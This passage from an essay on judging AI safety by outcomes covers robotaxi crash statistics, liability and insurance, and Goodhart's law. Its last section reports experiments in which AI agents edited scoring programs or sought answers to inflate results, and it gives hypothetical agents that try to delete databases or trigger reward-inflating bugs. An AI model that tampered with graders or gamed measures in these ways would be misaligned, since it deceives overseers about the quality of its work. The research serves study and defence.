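Detecting a difference in injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles needed for deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. Larger improvements also take fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars were 80% safer than human drivers instead of 20%, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that they cause fewer deaths.

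Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before companies released them to the public. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

### What the robotaxi record can settle

That fleet became Waymo, which now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes.

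The published differences imply the following totals, whoever was at fault. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known and crashes as independent:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

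*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an outside check on Waymo's own figures. The study, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They set aside 78% of the 736 robotaxi crashes as too minor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes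 with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

Some kinds of crash were too rare to compare. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this figure is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record shows that it does better than human drivers, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected.

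Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers on these streets. The record does not yet show whether they have fewer fatal crashes, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test this. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

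Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes since then. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Even two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound at 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 2.2 in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied.

These comparisons have other limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not mean driving as well as a careful person. The software also keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

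If Waymo restarted counting miles with each new software version, then by the rule of three a version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a good version could do this within weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version before then.

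### Services that regulators restricted after single events

Regulators have not waited for this much evidence. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to shut down robotaxi programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, including by not showing officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her.

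RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash after an inevitable crash could stop the industry. But a single death can be strong evidence that something is wrong if the fleet has driven few miles. A fleet as safe as the average driver in Kalra and Paddock's figures has only a 3% chance of causing a death in its first 3 million miles. After 300 million miles, about three deaths would be normal.

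On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, although there had been no crash, and called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard". According to Sataua, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November, and in a separate incident a Waymo had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

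Waymo's injury statistics cover only surface streets, so they are little help in arguing against this decision. The three cars ran the same software and made the same mistake in the same place, which points to a fault rather than bad luck. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a set of corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

The penalty was also narrow. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and it can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. So California imposed the restriction because of an outcome, but will lift it based on evidence of the cars' abilities.

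### Strict liability and negligence

A regulator can restrict a service only if it notices the danger in time. Liability law applies after harm occurs, but the threat of liability can influence a company that knows more about its own risks than any regulator does.

Strict liability penalizes outcomes, because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to evaluate its process. A common test of negligence is whether the company skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If $300,000 a year of extra testing would have prevented $500,000 a year of expected harm, a developer who skipped the testing was negligent by this test.

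To apply that test, a court must know that the precaution existed and how well it would have worked. A court can manage this for a wet floor in a shop, but for an AI model, the relevant precaution might be a change to the training data that nobody outside the company ever considered. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the developer, who has better information and pays if it gets the answer wrong. It also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand.

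Under strict liability, a court still has to establish that the AI system caused the harm. If a system advises a hospital and a patient dies, proving causation may be as hard as judging whether the developer was careful enough. Strict liability also makes the developer pay when the user did something foolish, unless the law reduces the payment in such cases.

### Harm that is larger than the firm

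Under either rule, a company can lose no more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 analysis. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an AI system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected liability is only $100,000 a year because it can lose only its $1 billion. If the firm could remove the risk entirely for $500,000 a year, the benefit to society would be twice the cost, but the firm would spend more on the precaution than it saved in expected liability.

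A bond or clawback doesn't help much, because that money also comes from the firm. A harsher penalty doesn't help much either, since the firm is already losing everything.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability here. Suppose a precaution costs $80,000 a year and halves the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the firm's expected liability from $100,000 a year to $50,000, so the firm would spend $80,000 to save $50,000. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if disaster strikes. It saves the full $100,000, so it pays for the precaution, which prevents $500,000 a year of expected harm. This works only if the court knows which precaution to require, and that is what people are least likely to know about an unfamiliar AI system.

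The firm's size matters for both rules. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a $10 billion disaster, so limited assets would not weaken the threat of liability. But a large developer may put a risky product in a small subsidiary, or release a model that thousands of small companies then run. Some harms would bankrupt any firm. A pandemic that kills 10 million people does $100 trillion in harm if each life is valued at $10 million, a typical figure in US government analysis.

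### Making smaller accidents pay for larger risks

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for uninsurable risk, the chance of a harm too large for anyone to compensate. He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development. When a system caused a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

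In Shavell's problem, the firm ignores $900,000 of the $1 million in expected harm each year. Suppose its system also causes an average of two small accidents a year because of the same weakness that could cause the disaster. Adding $450,000 in punitive damages for each small accident would make the firm pay, on average, the missing $900,000 a year while it could still pay.

The small accidents serve as a surrogate for the disaster, and they can fail as other surrogates do. A developer could add a filter that prevented the small accidents but left the weakness in place. The developer would then stop paying damages, although the risk of disaster had not changed. Weil responds by linking damages to how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This improves the incentive but requires the court to understand a good deal about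 the system.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a jury would have to guess. Weil replies that every policy on such risks depends on a guess, and that ordinary damages in effect set the risk at zero. A sceptical judge might still want a firmer basis before letting a jury pick a number, because expert estimates differ by factors of a thousand. A legislature or an agency could publish a standard estimate for courts to use, which would at least make awards consistent.

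American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. An extra $450,000 for a small accident that did $20,000 of damage would be more than 22 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case, and that would include most potential victims of a catastrophe.

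Critics also worry that developers would abandon useful products, since they receive only part of the benefit and would pay for all of the harm. Governments can reward the benefits separately, for instance by subsidising medical research, while still making developers pay for the risk. A harder objection to answer is that a catastrophe may come without any small accident before it, in which case punitive damages would never apply. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which has an effect before anything goes wrong.

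### Liability law and insurance in 2026

The law has moved a little towards strict liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by an AI system will have to prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the maker refuses to disclose evidence. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI.

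In the United States, such claims depend mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but claimants must still prove their case.

Insurance can extend a small firm's liability beyond its assets. If the law required Shavell's $1 billion firm to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year, equal to the expected harm. If the insurer gave a discount for good precautions, the firm would have a reason to take them. An insurer may demand audits before it agrees to cover the firm.

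The insurer, however, has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance was no higher, which would take a hundred similar firms three centuries to accumulate.

Insurance works much better for frequent harms. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, they were 86% and 90% lower.

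Actuaries use credibility weighting to price a risk with a short record. They average the system's own claims with those of a comparable group, and give the system's claims more weight as they accumulate. If the estimate is $100 in claims per car from a robotaxi system's own record and $500 from the comparable group's, a weight of 25% on its own record gives a premium of $400, and a weight of 75% gives $200. When the cars move to new roads or weather, the old record should get less weight. An AI catastrophe has no comparable group, so actuaries have no group figure to use.

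Insurers' behaviour reflects the difference. Waymo is arranging insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners for its planned services in London and Munich. British law makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. By contrast, standard wording available since January 2026 lets US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A few specialist insurers cover AI errors, but only for ordinary business losses, which are far smaller than the loss in Shavell's example.

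Nuclear power offers a partial model for larger harms. US reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. The law caps their total liability, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accidents.

### Whether near misses can supply the missing evidence

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so counting them might reveal a danger sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with trained operators on board. It counted both real collisions and simulated ones that would probably have happened if the operator had not taken over. Minor collisions were frequent enough to detect moderate or large differences in their rate, but the same mileage could show very little about deaths.

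Estimating the rate of disasters from near misses also requires knowing how often a near miss becomes a disaster, which can differ greatly between systems. Among human drivers in Waymo's comparison, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only 3 were. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, 3 or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. Differences in how Waymo and the police classify injuries may explain some of the gap, but Waymo's crashes are probably also milder. Using the human rate therefore overestimates how dangerous Waymo is, and it could underestimate the danger of another system.

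Counting near misses does not by itself give a tighter upper bound on the rate of disasters. Suppose an AI agent does a million jobs and tries to delete a live database in 100 of them, and a safeguard blocks every attempt. That is one attempt per 10,000 jobs. By the rule of three, the safeguard's failure rate could be as high as 3 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives a disaster rate of up to 3 in a million jobs, which is the same bound the rule gives for a million jobs without a disaster. The bound is the same for any number of near misses, because that number cancels out in the multiplication.

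An agent's attempts to delete a database become useful for estimating the risk of disaster once someone tests the safeguard separately. If engineers deliberately make 30,000 deletion attempts and the safeguard blocks them all, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Combined with the observed rate of the agent's attempts, this gives a disaster rate of about 1 in 100 million jobs. Proving that directly would take 300 million jobs without a disaster. The estimate holds only if the engineers' attempts resemble the agent's. It would be meaningless if the agent tried to delete the database only when the safeguard was offline.

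Near misses are also easier to hide than disasters. The authorities will learn of a pedestrian's death whatever the company does, but the company may be the only one to know that a car almost hit someone. US rules require robotaxi operators to report crashes that involve specified property damage, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a death or hospital admission (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). That list does not include driving through a closed construction area without hitting anything.

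Penalizing near misses gives companies a reason not to record them. Aviation has dealt with this by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. An AI developer could get similar protection for reporting near misses, while remaining fully liable for actual harm.

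### Why a later penalty cannot correct an irreversible loss

Selection and learning only work if there are more attempts after a failure. A pea plant gets more attempts because it can survive without any one nodule. If an AI system's first failure destroys what people wanted to protect, removing the system afterwards only prevents a second failure. If the system produced a pathogen or a self-copying program that no longer depends on it, removing the system may not prevent further harm either.

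Market selection is useless when disasters are very rare. If ten firms each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, a disaster will happen about once every thousand years, and until then the careless firms will have lower costs than the careful ones. Mohseni's condition fails here because even removing a firm from the market is too weak a penalty when detection is this rare.

The threat of a penalty can still deter firms before any harm occurs. But a firm that wrongly thinks its system is safe will not respond to any penalty, however large. Compensation cannot always repair the mistake either. A court can order a firm to pay for replacing a lost building, but when someone dies, it can only award money to the survivors.

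Precautions can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible loss recoverable. A company that keeps offline backups can let an agent manage its database and dismiss the agent if it deletes something. Starting a new system on a small share of the work likewise limits the harm from faults that show up early. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot schemes for driverless cars, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Such measures limit the damage from a single failure, so sanctions imposed afterwards can still be useful. If even the first failure would be unacceptable, someone has to judge the system before it runs.

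## Why a measure stops tracking its goal once it is rewarded

Even when results are frequent, quick and easy to count, people can spoil a measure by acting on it. Suppose a company pays for an AI agent by the number of support cases it closes. Before the company paid this way, closed cases were a good guide to solved problems, because agents mostly closed a case after solving the problem. The payment affects which agents the company keeps, how vendors build them and how the agents behave, and each of these effects can make closed cases a worse guide.

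### Four ways the connection fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from selection alone. If the company tries out many agents and keeps those that close the most cases, it will keep some because they solved many problems and others because their customers gave up quickly.

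The effect is easy to calculate if an agent's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Let zero stand for the average agent, *V* for the variance of value and *E* for the variance of the error. Then

expected value = score × *V*/(*V* + *E*)

If the variances of the value and the error are equal, an agent that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. If the error's variance is a quarter of the value's, the expected value is 3.2. Collecting more results per agent reduces error due to luck, but not a lasting error, such as a rude tone that makes customers leave.

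Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from its goal at the extremes. Regressional failure is also fairly harmless by itself. An agent that scores 8 in this example has an expected value of 4, so the company still gains by selecting more strictly.

In extremal failure, selection pushes the measure outside the range in which people checked it. Perhaps the company's past agents took 5 to 20 minutes per case, and the faster ones solved more problems. But an agent that takes 30 seconds may not have time to look up the customer's account. The relationship between speed and problems solved may have been curved all along, and the company saw only the straight part. Or it may change abruptly at some boundary, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

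Causal failure results from the company's own intervention. Suppose it notices that solved cases tend to close sooner, so it sets its help desk to close every case after a day of silence. More cases close, but the agents solve no more problems. Even a helpful intervention can make the measure less informative. If the company gives its agents only password resets, they will solve and close more cases, but the remaining differences between their scores will mostly reflect luck.

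Adversarial failure requires another party with different goals. A vendor that earns money for each closed case might split one complaint into three cases or hide the button that reopens closed cases. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

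A vendor can also exploit the company's selection without any such payment. A vendor that wants customers' personal data can offer several versions of its agent and make sure the ones that close the most cases also collect the most data. The company will then choose those versions itself. Training can produce similar exploits that no vendor intended.

### Why rare but large errors matter

The calculation that turned a score of 4 into an expected value of 2 assumes normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Many real quantities are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

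Suppose the number of problems that agents solve per day varies normally, with a standard deviation of 10. For 999 agents in 1,000, closed cases match solved problems exactly. The other one is no better than average at solving problems, but has found a way to record 100 extra closures a day. The correlation between closed cases and solved problems is still about 0.95. The company then keeps only the agents that close far more cases than normal:

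| Minimum closures above normal | Share of chosen agents using the trick | Problems solved above normal, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 22.7 |
| 30 | 43% | 18.9 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.3 |

With the strictest standard, the company ends up with agents that are barely better than average. Honest agents that close 40 extra cases are so rare that the agents using the trick far outnumber them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the selected systems falls back to the average as selection becomes stricter. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, their expected value rises without limit. The table covers only part of the heavy-tailed case because its trick has a fixed size. An agent that closed 130 extra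 cases would need real ability as well as the trick, whereas a heavy-tailed error can always be larger.

Developers often penalise a model in training for departing from its earlier behaviour, partly to prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent could handle its cases as before but, once in a million cases, trigger a bug that records a billion closures. Its average would rise to about 1,000 recorded closures per case, with almost no change in its behaviour and no more problems solved.

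*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which further selection on the measure is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. In one of the strong cases, value has an upper limit and the measure's error has a heavy tail. Stricter selection then raises expected value at first but later lowers it, until the chosen systems are no better than ones picked at random.

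For heavy-tailed errors like these, they suggest a rough limit on how selective people should be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, people should choose no fewer than the top 49%, and with a correlation of 0.99, no fewer than the top 14%. Choosing only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 would keep the measure informative down to about the top one in 50 billion. The limit for heavy tails can be too cautious, since the company in the table could safely choose the top 2% with a correlation of only 0.95. But nobody can tell from the correlation alone which case applies.

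El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. They drew 100,000 versions of the system and scored each with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, but the version that scored highest had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

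Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to value. This is doubtful for support agents, because those that make it hard to reach a person may have both large errors and low value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped this assumption and found that strict selection still raised value when value and error were both normally distributed and value varied more than the error.

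But they also constructed a case where large errors occurred mainly in systems of low value, and selection drove expected value towards zero, the lowest possible level. Expected value fell faster when the error's tail was lighter, because only systems of very low value then had errors large enough to reach the highest scores. Doubling the minimum score could cut expected value to a quarter or, with a lighter tail, to a sixteenth.

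Researchers do not yet know how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small and are now old, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The errors in a count of closed cases, which a single software bug can inflate, could be heavy-tailed.

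### When the measure leaves something out

A company that pays for closed cases probably also wants accurate answers and careful handling of customers' data. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Paying more for a measured task makes the agent work harder on it but draws attention away from the others.

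Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer also checks quality, the workers may still wear out the machines.

Suppose a vendor has 40 hours a week to improve its support agent and divides them between making it close cases faster and making its answers more accurate. Let the value to the company be the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on accuracy, because a fast agent is useless if its answers are wrong. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400, a split of 30 and 10 gives 300, and spending every hour on speed gives 0. If the company pays only for closed cases, the vendor has a reason to spend all 40 hours on speed. Under a flat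 fee it has no such reason, so the company can ask for an even split.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the incentive for a measured task should be weaker the harder the competing tasks are to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures exist for some of the work. This assumes the agent will do some work without being paid for results, and a vendor on a flat fee might do as little as possible.

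The multitask argument also applies to an AI model in training because, unlike the argument for weakening incentives because of noise, it does not depend on risk aversion. A developer may therefore do better to give the number of closed cases little weight in training, even if it can count them perfectly.

Another solution is to divide the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The company could pay a fee per password reset for one agent and a flat fee for another that handles disputes. It can also replace incentives with restrictions, such as allowing only the customer to close a case.

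*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared such contracts to the reward functions that developers give AI systems, since both express the designer's intentions incompletely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) modelled an AI system whose reward omits some of the attributes that people value. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and the system keeps changing the world to increase its reward.

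They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. This would raise the reward, so the process could not have settled.

One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its owners value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but reward only revenue and quality. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and wellbeing, and no attribute can fall below zero:

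| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first, optimisation improves the platform because its owners had neglected revenue and quality. Further optimisation makes it worse than it was at the start, even though the reward keeps rising.

### Neth's objections to the model

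Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify a condition under which optimising an incomplete reward eventually does unlimited harm. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the world stays feasible and above a given level of value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls this condition Compactness and argues that it is both too weak and too strong.

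Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because harm follows only if some attribute the measure omits can fall far enough. In Neth's example, people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of 4.25. If people start with 3 of each, they end up worse off, because their total was 6. If they start with 2 of each, they gain slightly. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

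It is too strong because it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and an incomplete reward can do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Neth's example meets Actual Balance when people start with 3 of each, but not when they start with 2.

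Actual Balance is fairly easy to apply to the support agent. The company can ask whether it would prefer its current service to one that closed as many cases as possible but gave the least accurate answers possible. If so, it should not reward closed cases without limit. Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and do not show how quickly the damage occurs. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions, so it does not cover a vendor that responds strategically to the measure.

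### When to stop optimising

If a proxy helps at first and does harm later, a developer needs to know when to stop optimising it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues studied this problem in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using small simulated environments such as grids that an agent has to cross. They generated true rewards and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, then calculated how the agent would behave as they optimised each proxy harder.

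In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after some point. This percentage includes even very small falls and depends on which proxies the researchers generated, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems. But the experiments show that the problem can arise without a clever agent or a deliberately bad proxy.

Their explanation is geometric. The agent's possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and the agent moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. But when the agent reaches a side, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

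For example, the support agent can at first close more cases by solving more problems. Once it has solved every problem it can, the remaining ways to increase the number of closed cases may all involve getting rid of customers.

Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. A developer chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and tracks how much the proxy rises for each unit of change in the agent's behaviour. It stops training when this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. That threshold is half the highest rate when θ is 30 degrees and about 17% of it when θ is 10 degrees, so the developer can train for longer on a proxy it trusts more.

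The rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost an average of 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It lost this reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the chosen angle would fall, even if most would still rise. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. Experts could estimate the angle by judging some of the agent's behaviour directly, but only if they can evaluate at least part of the work.

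### A formula for care about an imperfect measure

An AI system may also come to value the measure itself. In Mohseni's model of bargaining between people and AI, a system's alignment α is the weight it gives to human welfare, and it gives the remaining 1 − α to its own goal. Suppose it values a proxy instead, and only a fraction ψ of the proxy follows human welfare, while the rest is a constant. Mohseni calls ψ the fidelity of the proxy, and proves that the system will bargain as if its alignment were

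αψ/(1 − α + αψ)

With a nominal alignment of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.5, the effective alignment is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. With a fidelity of 0.1, it is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, so the system gives slightly more weight to its own goal than to people.

Expressed as a ratio, a nominal alignment of 0.9 gives human welfare nine times the weight of the system's own goal, and a fidelity of 0.5 cuts this to 4.5 times. Reaching an effective alignment of 0.9 would then require a nominal alignment of about 0.95, or about 0.99 if the fidelity were 0.1. A strongly aligned system can therefore remain fairly well aligned with a mediocre proxy, but not with a very poor one.

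Mohseni probably understates the danger of reward hacking by treating it as a reduction in fidelity. In the formula, the part of the proxy that does not follow human welfare is constant, so the system gains nothing by trying to increase it. But a support agent can close more cases by driving customers away, which harms them. The formula describes a measure that only partly tracks what people want, and a measure that rewards harm would be worse.

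### When a measure survives pressure

A proxy can remain useful under selection pressure, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people should test it under the same pressures they intend to apply. Old records of closed cases and solved problems are not enough, because they predate the payment for closing cases. The company could pay a few vendors per closed case for a month, then check a sample of the cases with the customers. This trial would still miss tricks that vendors took longer than a month to find.

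Limiting how hard a system optimises also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But it also proves that, however little information people provide, some proxy will improve on the present if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The proof does not show how to find that proxy or choose the right constraint.

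The company with the dishonest agents could limit its own selection in a similar way. If it chose at random among all agents with at least 20 extra closures, the chosen agents would solve 22.7 extra problems on average. If it required 40 extra closures, they would solve only 1.3 extra. Kwa and colleagues also note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the failure they describe in training. The limit is hard to set, however, because the company can see how many closures each agent has but not how many problems it solved.

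People can also update the measure as it stops tracking the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can lead to the best achievable outcome if the reward always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least at the margin, and the system leaves the others unchanged. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

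Neth considers a more modest strategy of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. The company would need to know only whether its customers were better or worse off than before. Even that is difficult to know if the harm appears late, or if something else, such as a faulty new product, is causing more problems at the same time.

A measure tracks its goal longest when a system can raise it only by delivering the benefit, such as the amount of nitrogen a legume receives from its root bacteria. For refund requests, the company could pay an agent for each refund that reaches a customer's bank account instead of for each closed case. The agent could no longer earn money by ignoring people until they gave up, but it could still do so by refunding people who were owed nothing, so the company would have to subtract the cost of those refunds.

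## What AI systems have done when only results were scored

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. Researchers can count how often an AI system does this in an experiment because they usually know the true result as well as the score. Many of the measurements come from programming, where a program grades the work and the agent often runs on the same computer as the grader.

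### Agents that edit the grader or look for the answer

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave AI agents three machine-learning jobs: predicting which borrowers were credit risks, recognising objects in small pictures, and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Each agent could edit the files in a working folder, including the program that trained the predictor and the program that calculated its score. A separate reference program calculated the true score.

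An agent could cheat by changing the scoring program or by training on the test data. Atinafu and Cohen first wrote scripts that did both, to see which protections worked. Without protection, the scripts succeeded in all 120 runs with each of two language models. Scoring with a clean copy of the program from outside the agent's working folder stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the training on it, so stopping both took both protections.

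The researchers then gave the jobs to ordinary agents, using a prompt that asked for a better score and did not suggest cheating. The agents tried to change the scoring in half of the runs but never used the test data in training. None of these changes affected the result when the outside copy did the scoring. This protection raised the median running time by about 25 to 31%, but full protection added about 2% in control runs that changed nothing.

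The 50% figure is weak evidence about today's agents because the two models tested, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old. The researchers also counted any edit to the main scoring file as an attempt, and some edits may have been clumsy rather than deceptive. They pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly 50% for both models could mean that one design always edited the file and the other never did. The result on protection is more reliable, because an outside copy works whatever the reason for the edit.

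Much newer models look for shortcuts too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine of them on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. The projects' programmers had already solved each task, so Gui blocked the internet and removed later versions of the code so that the models could not find those solutions. Each model attempted each task three times, and could read the code but not change it.

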